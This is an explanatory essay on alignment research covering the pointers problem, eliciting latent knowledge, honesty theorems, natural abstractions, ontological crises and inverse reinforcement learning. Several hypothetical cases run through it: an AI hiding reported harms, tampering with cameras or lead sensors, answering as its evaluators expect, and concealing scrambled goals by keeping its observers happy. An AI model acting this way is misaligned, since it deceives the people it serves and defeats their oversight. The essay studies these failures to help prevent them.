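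Let V be the variables a person cares about and x everything she sees. She wants U(V) to be high, but she can judge only her estimate of it:

E_H[U(V) | x] = Σ P_H(v | x) · U(v)

The H marks her own world-model. An AI that learns from her judgements learns about this estimate, which may differ from U(V).

Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a distant country, but none of the pictures show it. She ranks this world about as high as a peaceful one. For a few other worlds, the pictures include news broadcasts about mass graves, and she ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that she dislikes seeing mass graves in the news, and favour worlds where the killing goes unreported.

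Suppose she assigns −100 to a world with a genocide and 0 to a world without one, and thinks that one in a thousand worlds that look normal in pictures contains a hidden genocide. Her estimate is then −100 when the pictures show mass graves and −0.1 when they look normal. Preventing the genocide raises her estimate by 99.9, and so does keeping it out of the pictures. An AI that maximises her estimate will do whichever is easier.

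The AI could describe its possible actions and ask a person to rank them. Wentworth points out that this works only if the person can predict the results of each action, which requires an accurate world-model and a great deal of thought. The person also needs concepts for what the AI proposes. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

Watching what she does is no better. Suppose her utility is a sum with one term for each person's happiness. When a decision affects only her neighbour, she can compare the options using her neighbour's term alone. If nothing she does ever affects a certain stranger, her behaviour will contain no information about how much she cares about that stranger.

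### How the connection can fail

To an agent, a latent variable in its own model, such as "tree", seems to be a thing in the world. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, that variable corresponds to in the world or in another agent's model. At least three things can go wrong.

A human value may depend on a concept that has no counterpart in the AI's world-model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants actual ghosts to be happy, but there are none, so it is unclear what an AI should do for her. Depression is a less exotic example. Clinicians group certain symptoms under this name because it helps them predict how a patient will feel and which treatments may work. An AI that predicts each symptom from finer causes might have no variable that matches this grouping. This is ontology mismatch, and searching the AI's model more carefully won't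 resolve it, because someone has to decide what the clinicians would want if they knew about the finer causes.

The AI may also have a counterpart to a human concept that nobody can locate. Wentworth expects "tree" to have a counterpart, since even an alien would notice that examining one tree gives information about others. But a neural network stores what it has learned as unlabelled numbers. Designers can look for a function of those numbers whose output matches a person's judgements, but in the training kitchen the output of a function that detects clarity would match the owner's judgements about safety every time.

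Finally, an AI may have the right concept, and its designers may know where the network represents it, but the AI may still optimise a person's estimate of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. For example, a robot that understood lead poisoning perfectly could reassure its owner by tampering with her lead sensor. Better tools for inspecting networks would help designers locate the concept, but would not by themselves stop the robot from doing this.

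Wentworth describes the resulting dilemma for an AI that wants to help a person. If the AI plans with her world-model, its predictions will contain her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, the variables that her utility depends on may be undefined. The AI can avoid this dilemma if there is a translation from its variables to hers, and the theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which such a translation must exist.

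Even a correct translation leaves things out. Suppose an AI keeps track of bacteria, while a person has only the concept of being sick. Sickness looks random to her, and she can't ask about the bacteria that cause it. This may matter less than it seems, because bacteria matter to her only through the sickness they cause, and she can ask about sickness. She will learn of it from the AI's translated forecasts as long as they reach far enough ahead. If the harm takes decades to appear and the AI forecasts only a few weeks ahead, she will approve a plan that she would have rejected had she known about the harm.

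### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the AI knows something important that people can't see. An AI controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve.

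Many of these sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. More cameras would make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools every camera. They also consider it dangerous to run a powerful search for such plans.

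However, the predictor has to take tampering into account to predict the footage correctly after someone has tampered with the camera, so the information is somewhere in its model. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the AI to report this information eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues note that "latent" means latent to the people asking the questions.

An obvious approach is to train a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases where they are confident of the answer, such as those where a weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering would be easy to spot. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does something nobody can understand.

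### Translating or simulating

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into the person's terms.

Both can be written as formulas. Let x be the footage and actions, s a state of affairs in the person's model, and z a state of affairs in the AI's model. A person answers a question q by first inferring how likely each s is, then applying some rule A that turns those probabilities into an answer. The human simulator copies this procedure:

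Simulator(q, x) = A(q, P_H(s | x))

The direct translator makes the inference in the AI's model and converts the result with a function g:

Translator(q, x) = A(q, g(P_AI(z | x)))

For example, the AI's model might record what is at every point in space, while the person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The function g finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which description fits.

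Suppose the person thinks that a certain kind of plan keeps the diamond safe 95% of the time, leads to a theft the camera shows 4% of the time, and leads to a theft the camera misses 1% of the time. The footage shows the diamond in place, which rules out a visible theft. She now thinks the diamond is safe with probability 95/96, or about 99%, so the human simulator answers that it is still there. But the AI's model includes a thief who has swapped the diamond for a fake, so the direct translator answers that it is gone.

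In training, people could tell what had happened, so both reporters gave the same answers and earned the same score. If the people had made any mistakes, the human simulator would have scored higher, because it would have repeated them.

When the labels are perfect, it is unclear whether training would favour the human simulator or the direct translator. The human simulator doesn't need g, which could be very complicated. The direct translator doesn't need a model of how people interpret video, and the predictor has already done most of the computation it needs. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the human simulator is the likelier result. They look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, then look for a better method, and repeat this until they can't find such a case. They assume that the person and the AI both reason with networks of probabilities. They concede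 that a real AI would be messier, but they don't expect that to make honesty easier to achieve.

Small changes to the scene might help to distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. If the diamond is there and moves by a centimetre, neither reporter's answer should change. If a thief has replaced it with a fake, a person would notice a slight error in the fake's reflection, so the error would change the human simulator's answer from "safe" to "stolen", although the theft is almost the same. The direct translator would answer "stolen" with or without the error. One could therefore train the reporter to give similar answers in similar situations. But someone has to define which situations are similar inside the AI's model, and the easiest way to compare them is by the footage, which a thief can fake.

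### Honesty and truthfulness

Friedl and colleagues turn this problem into a set of definitions and theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer in the agent's own world-model. If the agent sees o and the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

Their example is a football referee who relies on assistants to judge whether a player is offside. One referee has assistants who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has assistants who are always right, but he wrongly believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but not truthful, in his case because his world-model is wrong.

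If neither problem is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent's observations determine Y and the agent does well enough under a wide range of shifts, its best guess about Y is always correct. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that such an agent must have a nearly correct causal model, and needs the same assumptions as that theorem.

This makes it sensible to reward an agent for correct answers. If a referee earns a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirms, he should always report what he thinks most likely. But developers rarely have an infallible way to check answers. They can't base a reward directly on something they can't see, so they have to use an evaluator's best guess.

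### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that learns to check computer code. Engineers give it pieces of code labelled correct or incorrect. Later it receives adversarial code with flaws too subtle for the engineers to find. The AI could have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what label an engineer would give it. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the engineer's label an evaluation simulator.

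| Code | Engineer's label | Honest agent that finds every flaw | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious flaw, in training | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle flaw, after the shift | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Their term for training in which two utility functions always have the same optimal policies is goal-environment ambiguity.

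Lemma 1 applies to any goal, including ones unrelated to answering questions. Suppose training is ambiguous between the intended utility function and a second one, and that under some other conditions every policy that is optimal for the second function is very bad for the intended one. Then a training method that might produce any agent that behaves optimally in training might produce one that misgeneralises. The proof, like the proof of the average-reward theorem, uses an agent that optimally pursues the second function everywhere.

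Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what the agent sees, differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, the engineers might always approve code with a certain kind of memory error. The agent then gets more reward by calling such code correct, so every agent that maximises the reward is dishonest. Random mistakes do not have this effect, because if the engineers mislabel one piece of code in ten at random, the true answer still matches their label 90% of the time.

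The theorem applies to agents that get the highest possible reward. Real training usually stops slightly short of that, so it might still produce an agent that always answers truthfully if the memory error is rare.

Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. "Give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" then have the same optimal policies in training, so by Lemma 1 training may produce the evaluation simulator. Adding harder examples with reliable labels would narrow the gap, but the theorem still applies if the evaluator would be wrong under any remaining conditions.

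### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 covers only training strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, the strategy could produce any of the agents that behave optimally in training. The honest agent is one of these, so the theorem does not predict that training will produce a dishonest one.

According to the paper's abstract, the result rules out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. This claim is broader than the theorem. A training method might use only behaviour and still tend strongly towards simple solutions. If developers could show that the honest agent was the simpler one, their strategy would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply. Nobody has shown this for large neural networks. Friedl and colleagues instead suggest basing some of the feedback on what happens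 inside the agent, but they do not offer a solution of their own.

The assumptions in some ways make the developers' task easier. Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. They also assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, and that the evaluator has a correct world-model and is limited only by seeing too little. An AI that shares every concept with its developers can still learn to answer dishonestly, by telling them what they would have concluded anyway.

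The definition of honesty does not apply if the agent's model lacks the relevant variable. An agent with no variable for safety, for example, has no most probable value of safety to report. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in such a case, and leave the question open. How often such cases will arise depends on how many human concepts an advanced AI would have.

### Would most minds learn the same concepts?

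The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against it, describes these concepts as summaries that capture the information relevant for prediction. Wentworth proposed the hypothesis and thinks it is probably right. If it is, an AI would have concepts such as "person" and "tree" because they are useful for predicting the world, whatever the AI wants. The hypothesis is about the things people value, and an AI could have all of these concepts without any variable for how much people value each one.

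In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic about advanced AI, to this hypothesis. He believes Yudkowsky basically rejects it, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right at about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable, because people could not express any instruction in terms that kept its meaning inside the AI. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fit this concept and needed fewer resources.

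Yudkowsky replied that he expects a mixture. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of an electron. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on what takes effort for a human brain. An AI with nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them. When a reader in the same discussion asked for more examples, the reply listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective.

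Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are both heavily reflective. Much of what people want concerns their own pleasure and pain, or control over their own future. An AI could therefore agree with us about all of physics and still lack the concepts that matter most.

One objection is that human minds are part of the environment, so an AI that predicts people well needs to model what they find easy, painful or desirable, even if it has no such experiences. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* therefore expects human values to appear as fairly explicit variables in any good model of human behaviour, but sees no reason to think the AI would adopt those values.

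Wentworth answered Yudkowsky a year and a half later and accepted part of each argument. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for predicting humans, but that an AI would not use it in its own thinking as people do. This brings the two positions closer, since Yudkowsky had also allowed that an AI might have some counterpart to this concept.

### An AI that models everything as quantum fields

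Wentworth uses an extreme case to explain how an AI could deal with people without using their concepts. Suppose an AI represents the whole world as quantum fields. It can predict what any person will do, because people are made of those fields, but nothing in its reasoning corresponds to "person" or "company". To give it a goal about a company, someone would have to specify the company in terms of fields.

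A reader objected that the AI could easily find out what people mean. It could predict whether a person would call any given arrangement of fields a company, so it could follow an instruction in human terms.

But this makes the AI a human simulator. The prediction is reliable for things people can see and understand. If a plan produced an empty shell that looked like a thriving company, the AI would correctly predict that people would approve. Another commenter added that the AI might also have to act when there is no person present to predict. It would then depend on whatever stand-in for human judgement it had learned, which could be very strange in a model made of quantum fields.

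Other participants doubted that the choice is between human concepts and alien ones. One suggested that human concepts are good enough for predictions of a certain accuracy, and that a much more accurate model has to use different ones. Advanced AIs might then converge with one another but not with us. Another questioned whether there is always a fact about what a less capable system's concepts refer to. A thermostat's behaviour is consistent with a goal of keeping the right temperature at its sensor, in the room or in the whole world. What people want might look just as ambiguous to a superintelligent AI.

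### Evidence that would separate the two views

Reflective concepts are a better test of who is right than concepts such as "tree" or "electron", which both Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect AI systems to have. Researchers could fit a function of a network's internal state that identifies, for example, whether a person is in pain in ordinary cases, then try it on unusual ones. If most human concepts translate, as Wentworth expects, a fairly short function should keep working. If Yudkowsky is right, it should often fail, or need so many corrections that it is hardly a translation.

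The unusual cases have to include some where people would be fooled but the researchers know the truth, such as a patient who is in pain but can't show it. Otherwise, the function might identify what an observer would believe about the patient instead of whether the patient is in pain, since an AI that predicts people well would also have a variable for the observer's belief.

A language model may have human concepts because it was trained on human writing, so finding them there would not show that most minds would form them. Finding similar concepts in a system trained without human text would be stronger evidence. But if human concepts only support predictions up to a certain accuracy, more accurate systems might not have them. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test as systems improved, especially in subjects where the systems had begun to predict much better than people.

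Even with a short and reliable translation between human concepts and an AI's, people could still disagree about whether machine learning can reliably give the AI any intended goal, even when its model contains a suitable concept. Yudkowsky suspects that he disagrees with others more about this than about concepts. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to manage it either. One way he hopes to do it is to find the part of an AI that searches for plans and direct it at a chosen concept. Researchers could try this on an AI that already has the concept, then change its environment and see what it pursues.

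## What happens to a goal when the agent replaces its world-model

An AI that pursues the right concept may later replace that concept with better ones. Suppose two household robots both want "good water". In their shared world-model, good water is clear and safe to drink, and bad water is cloudy and makes people ill. The robots have the same utility function and agree about which glasses of water are good. Then both learn that lead can make clear water harmful, and each has to decide whether such water is good. If they reach different answers, they will want different things from then on, although neither has made a factual mistake.

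When an agent replaces its world-model, its goal still refers to states or objects in the old ontology and may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

### Which agents face the problem

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designers specified this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new world-model may not contain atoms. In that case, it needs another way to evaluate the states in its new model.

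An agent whose utility depends only on its sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way, maximising the values it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. Wentworth gives much the same reason in the pointers problem.

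A fixed ontology would also prevent the crisis, but it would make the agent less powerful. Designers can't always start with the better ontology either, because a programmer who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the states, and may not understand states the agent has learned from experience. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later upgrades it.

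### Carrying the utility function across

De Blanc works with finite state models, in which the world is in one of a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the new state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and readings.

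The translation is a function φ that runs from the new states to the old ones. For each new state s, it gives a probability to every old state r. The new utility function is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r)

where the sum runs over the old states. A new state that corresponds entirely to one old state inherits its utility, and a state that corresponds partly to several gets a weighted average.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they nearly have the same structure, it should nearly do so. To find such a function, he adds a second one, φ⁻¹, which runs from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. Together they should let either model simulate the other. Someone who translates a new state into the old model, applies an action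 there and translates the result back should get roughly what the new model predicts:

φ⁻¹ T₀^x φ ≈ T₁^x and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

The same should hold in the opposite direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of functions with the smallest total divergence.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program found several solutions that no small change would improve. The best of ten runs matched the new left and right ends to the old ones, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It divided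 the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. As a result, only the right end gets a utility of 1, which agrees with intuition.

The ends are easy to match because the sensors identify them. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same function would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The agent would count standing in the middle as about half a success, and it is much less clear whether its designers would agree.

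### Two translations of good water

The kitchen is a smaller example with more at stake. The two old states are good water, with a utility of 1, and bad water, with a utility of −10. The three new states are clear water without lead, clear water with lead, and cloudy water. One could translate clear water with lead as good water, based on its appearance, or as bad water, based on its effect on the drinker.

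| New state | Utility if appearance decides | Utility if the effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no lead | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, lead | 1 | −10 |
| Cloudy | −10 | −10 |

Both translations agree with the old utility function about every glass in training. But if lead turns up on three days in ten and the robot can't test for it, a clear glass is worth 1 under the first translation and, as in the earlier example, −2.3 under the second. A robot using the first translation therefore brings the glass, while a robot using the second leaves it. The first robot now behaves like the clarity-seeking robot, although it started with the same goal as the second.

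If the robot's only sensor is a camera, de Blanc's method chooses the translation by appearance. Translating by effect would match leaded water, which looks clear, to an old state that always looks cloudy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would then be infinite, because the old state gives a clear image zero probability. If the robot also received reports of illness, neither old state would fit water that is clear and makes people ill. The method would then tend to match the water using whichever source of information was more reliable. It chooses φ before using any utilities, so the owner's reason for wanting good water cannot affect the choice.

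De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it applies only to one class of models and is too slow for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent gets new sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when their states are continuous.

In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it at least highly premature to look for specific algorithms, because the choice of ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another questioned the use of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can change when the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc partly answers the second objection by comparing the models in both directions. The kitchen example supports the first objection, since a better measure of predictive mismatch would still not show which kind of water the owner meant.

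People may not know how a goal should carry over to a new world-model. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, notes that the usual examples have a moderately obvious solution, and describes a scenario that its author would not know how to resolve. Relativity provides a case of this kind. Suppose an AI has the goal of maximising people's years of happiness, which doesn't specify how to count the years because nobody had needed to. The AI then learns that a traveller at 80% of the speed of light ages six years while ten pass on Earth. If it counts years by Earth's clocks, a traveller with 60 years left to live gets 100, so everyone should travel. If it counts the years that people experience before some fixed date on Earth, travellers lose 40% of those years, so everyone should stay at home.

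### When defining features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who led the CoinRun experiment with two candidate reward functions, calls the general pattern "model splintering". In one world-model, certain features always occur together, and people use a single concept for all of them. A new model includes cases where some of those features occur without the others.

In one of his examples, every object is either a smooth red cube that stays dark at night or a furry blue egg that glows. An AI gets a reward of 1 for each red object. It could describe this reward by any combination of the four features:

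R = α · red + β · smooth + γ · cube + δ · dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1

Every such formula gives 1 for an ordinary cube and 0 for an ordinary egg, so noticing more features does no harm while they still go together. But a furry red cube gets 1 − β, which is 1 if the AI ignores texture and 0 if it considers only texture. The formula could even give red a weight of −1, as long as the other weights add up to 2. It would still be right about every ordinary object, but it would penalise the AI for a furry, glowing red egg.

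An environment can produce such cases even if the agent's ontology stays the same. The classifier that labelled any animal in snow a wolf had not learned a new concept. An agent can also splinter its own goal by learning, as when the robot reads about lead while the water is still pure. Designers can watch for the first problem by checking for unfamiliar-looking inputs, but for the second they have to watch for changes in the agent's world-model.

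Honour is a human concept that split into several. At various times it has covered reputation, personal integrity, rank, chastity and a readiness to take revenge. Where these went together, honour could seem like a single thing. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer had programmed to increase people's honour. Its goal would not specify how to treat someone with great integrity who refuses to avenge an insult. Many people today would call that person honourable, but they extended the concept by choosing which parts to keep, a choice the old usage did not determine.

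The example also shows a limit to asking people for help. When a robot mistakes leaded water for good water, an owner who knows about the lead can correct the robot. But Homer might have had no settled answer about the man who refuses revenge, so asking him would only have moved the decision from the AI to him.

*Concept Extrapolation* (2023) proposes extending concepts safely beyond the point where they splinter, and applies the same idea to values and reward functions. It describes retraining on new data during deployment as essential. This could work for lead if someone tests the water and labels the glasses correctly, but people disagree about which labels are correct for honour.

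Economists study a related problem, in which a decision maker becomes aware of possibilities they had never considered. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes a rule called "reverse" Bayesianism, under which a discovery leaves the relative likelihoods of known possibilities unchanged. For example, if the robot had given good water a probability of 75% and bad water 25%, and it now gives a third kind 20%, the first two should fall to 60% and 20%. The rule covers beliefs, but *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that one of the key axioms behind it is that preferences about risk do not change with awareness. The theory therefore assumes stable values rather than explaining them. This assumption is easier to accept when a discovery adds a new outcome than when it divides an old one in two, as the discovery of lead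 does.

### How dangerous a crisis might be

Armstrong also wrote an informal typology of what could happen if methods like de Blanc's fail. It dates from October 2011, according to LessWrong's index page *ontological crisis*.

| Result of the crisis | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely, since its own discoveries probably caused the crisis | None |
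| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can't influence the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can influence the result | People may notice the change | Very high |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise | People will find the change hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its utility function resembles the old one with a little noise | Some built-in precautions may still work | High |

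The ranking depends partly on whether people would notice the scrambled goals, and readers challenged that part. One argued that an AI with bizarre goals has the same reason as any other AI to keep its human observers happy, so completely scrambled goals may be no easier to detect than subtly scrambled ones.

Readers also doubted the low rating in the second row. Armstrong expected an AI that could not affect its utility to become inactive, but it might collect resources to check whether it has any influence, or act on the small chance that it does. Another reader suggested that a subsystem, such as the one that manages memory, could keep working once the main goal no longer guided the AI's actions, and end up controlling the AI. These arguments lack experimental evidence, but they give designers a reason not to rely on confusion to make an AI harmless.

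### An agent that never changes its ontology

One of those readers denied that the type of AI Armstrong had in mind could abandon its ontology. Its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function use the same ontology, and evidence can only move probability among the possibilities that this ontology allows. If the evidence fits none of them well, the AI becomes more and more confused, unless its prior is rich enough for it to model the new observations in its old terms. Either way, the utility function still applies, although it may no longer correspond to reality as its designers intended.

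This works well for the corridor. An agent that can represent only four places could suppose that the third sometimes takes two moves to cross, and keep track of how far across it has moved. It would in effect be representing the fifth place using the original four, and "the right end" would still refer to the right end of the corridor.

It works less well in the kitchen. A robot whose world-model contains only good and bad water would have to describe leaded water either as good water that makes people ill or as bad water that looks clear. It now chooses between these same two translations by believing whichever its prior makes less improbable, and that belief determines the utility. Its goal is always defined, but it may still bring the glass of leaded water.

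So the reply removes the crisis in de Blanc's sense, where the agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal, but the translation could still be bad. De Blanc also considers a similar design, in which a programmer would give the agent a family of possible ontologies and translate its utility function into all of them before switching it on. The agent would always have a goal, but someone would still have to choose the method of translation.

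Other participants in these discussions suggested letting an agent build whatever models it likes but assign value only in its original concepts. To evaluate a plan, the agent would then need to use φ to translate its predictions back into those concepts. Another suggestion is to state goals at a high level, so they don't depend on the underlying physics. This should work for temperature, but it would not have helped with honour, which was already a high-level concept.

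The same reader argued that generalising values matters well before any ontological crisis, and that an AI which does it well until then will very probably continue to do so. De Blanc ends his paper with a similar suggestion, which is to give an agent one model with utilities for only some of its states and have it generalise to the rest. A change of ontology would then be another case of the problem that the CoinRun and flight-booking agents faced. But success in ordinary cases may be weak evidence about the harder ones. People can usually check how an AI has handled an unfamiliar flight or maze, but after a change of ontology they may lack the concepts to judge what it is doing.

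### Systems without an explicit utility function

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour rather than follow a utility function that someone wrote over a list of states. A neural network produces some output for every input, so a new concept can't leave its goal undefined. But the network can extend an old tendency to new cases in a way that nobody chose, without any error message to reveal it.

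An agent like PlaNet, which has separate learned models of the world and of reward, comes closer to de Blanc's case. If developers retrained only the world-model, its internal states might represent different situations than before. The reward model would then assign the wrong rewards to those states until the developers retrained it too.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tests parts of this problem in language models trained in a single setting, where each played an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The trained belief persisted when the model had standard assistant instructions or none, but the effect fell to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The beliefs also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks, and these effects recurred in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Some predictions failed; for example, models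 with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often, although the theory predicted the opposite. The results suggest that changing a model's beliefs can change its choices far from the training setting, but the training did not replace the concepts in which the model holds those beliefs.

Beliefs can also shift without further training. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines whether this happens by accident while a model does something like research. Revising beliefs consistently might limit the side effects. *VAL-Bench* (2025) considers AGM theory, a formal account of how to give up some beliefs while keeping the rest consistent. Applying it inside a neural network would require a way to tell when one internal representation contradicts or implies another, which researchers do not yet have.

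In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly modified themselves over 54 runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared among the stated values in most runs of every model, and no model developed a value favouring deception or power-seeking. This is mildly reassuring, but the paper cautions that stable stated values do not guarantee aligned behaviour. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blind judge could not tell apart. A model could also keep the word "honesty" while changing what it counts as honest, as people did with "honour".

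Researchers could test this more directly by teaching a model to pursue something like good water, then teaching it facts that divide the concept, without giving it new examples of the goal. They could repeat the test with the same facts in a different order or wording and check whether the resulting models make the same choice about the leaded glass.

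## Learning goals from people whose beliefs differ from the AI's

Suppose the household robot has learned that there is lead in the pipes, but its owner has not. It watches her drink a glass of tap water. If the robot assumes that she knows what it knows, it will conclude that she doesn't mind drinking lead, and her thanks when it brings her another glass will seem to confirm this. The robot learns the wrong goal because it is wrong about what she believes, even though it is right about the pipes.

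The same thing can happen when the person knows more than the robot. If the owner walks past the kitchen tap to one in the garage because she has heard about the corroded pipes, a robot that knows nothing about lead may conclude that she enjoys the walk.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what an agent wants, represented as a reward function, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is useful for tasks that people can demonstrate but can't easily define.

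Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write the standard method as an application of Bayes' rule. If ζ is the observed sequence of situations and actions, and R is a candidate reward function, then

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) · P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is the probability the observer gave to this reward function beforehand. P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with this reward function would act this way. To calculate it, the observer needs a behavioural model, an account of how goals lead to actions. A common one assumes that people usually choose the best action and make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones:

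P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Q depends on the dynamics, which are the probabilities that actions lead to particular outcomes. The standard method uses the true dynamics, so it assumes the person knows them.

A behavioural model is misspecified if it is wrong about how people act. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models are misspecified in most applications. For example, people are often averse to risk, and they discount future rewards in ways the models don't allow for. If a robot assumes its owner is well informed but the owner doesn't know about lead, the robot's model is also misspecified, and the robot can't detect the owner's ignorance.

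### People who plan with a simplified picture

Someone waiting to cross a road may stand in a bike lane without noticing it. Rane and colleagues point out that an observer who assumes she has noticed the lane might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle. People often plan with a simplified picture of a situation, which psychologists call a construal, because a full one takes too much effort. They can therefore overlook things in plain view.

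In another of the paper's examples, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

Suppose an observer watches her on three days. On the first, the courtyard is open and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the courtyard is closed and she goes to the restaurant. The observer starts with no idea which place she prefers, and expects that 95% of the time she will make the choice that looks best to her.

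If the observer assumes that she knows about the unlocked building, two of her three choices favour the restaurant. The probability of these choices is 0.05 · 0.95 · 0.95 ≈ 0.045 if she prefers the restaurant and 0.95 · 0.05 · 0.05 ≈ 0.0024 if she prefers the bakery, so the observer becomes 95% confident that she prefers the restaurant.

A second observer thinks there is a 30% chance that she believes the building is locked. In that case, someone who prefers the bakery would make these three choices with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. Averaged over both possible beliefs, the probability is 0.7 · 0.0024 + 0.3 · 0.857, or about 0.259. The second observer becomes 85% confident that she prefers the bakery, the opposite of what the first observer concluded from the same behaviour.

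The second observer is using joint inference, which considers pairs of a reward function R and a picture of the dynamics T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of inference in small grid worlds. Each contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue three-by-three blocks. Most squares in a block were dark and impassable, but some were light "notches" that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated every block as solid. The researchers paired each of these two views of the blocks with a preference for the pink or the yellow goal, and sent the resulting four kinds of walker through three grids.

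The two methods did about equally well on walkers who used the notches. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches. This walker could reach the pink goal in only one grid and went to the yellow goal in the other two. Inferring the reward alone gave high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while joint inference correctly identified the preference for pink.

A hundred people then watched replays of the same walks and said whether each walker knew about the notches and whether each preferred pink.

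| Walker | People who correctly identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Uses notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Ignores notches, prefers pink | 70% |
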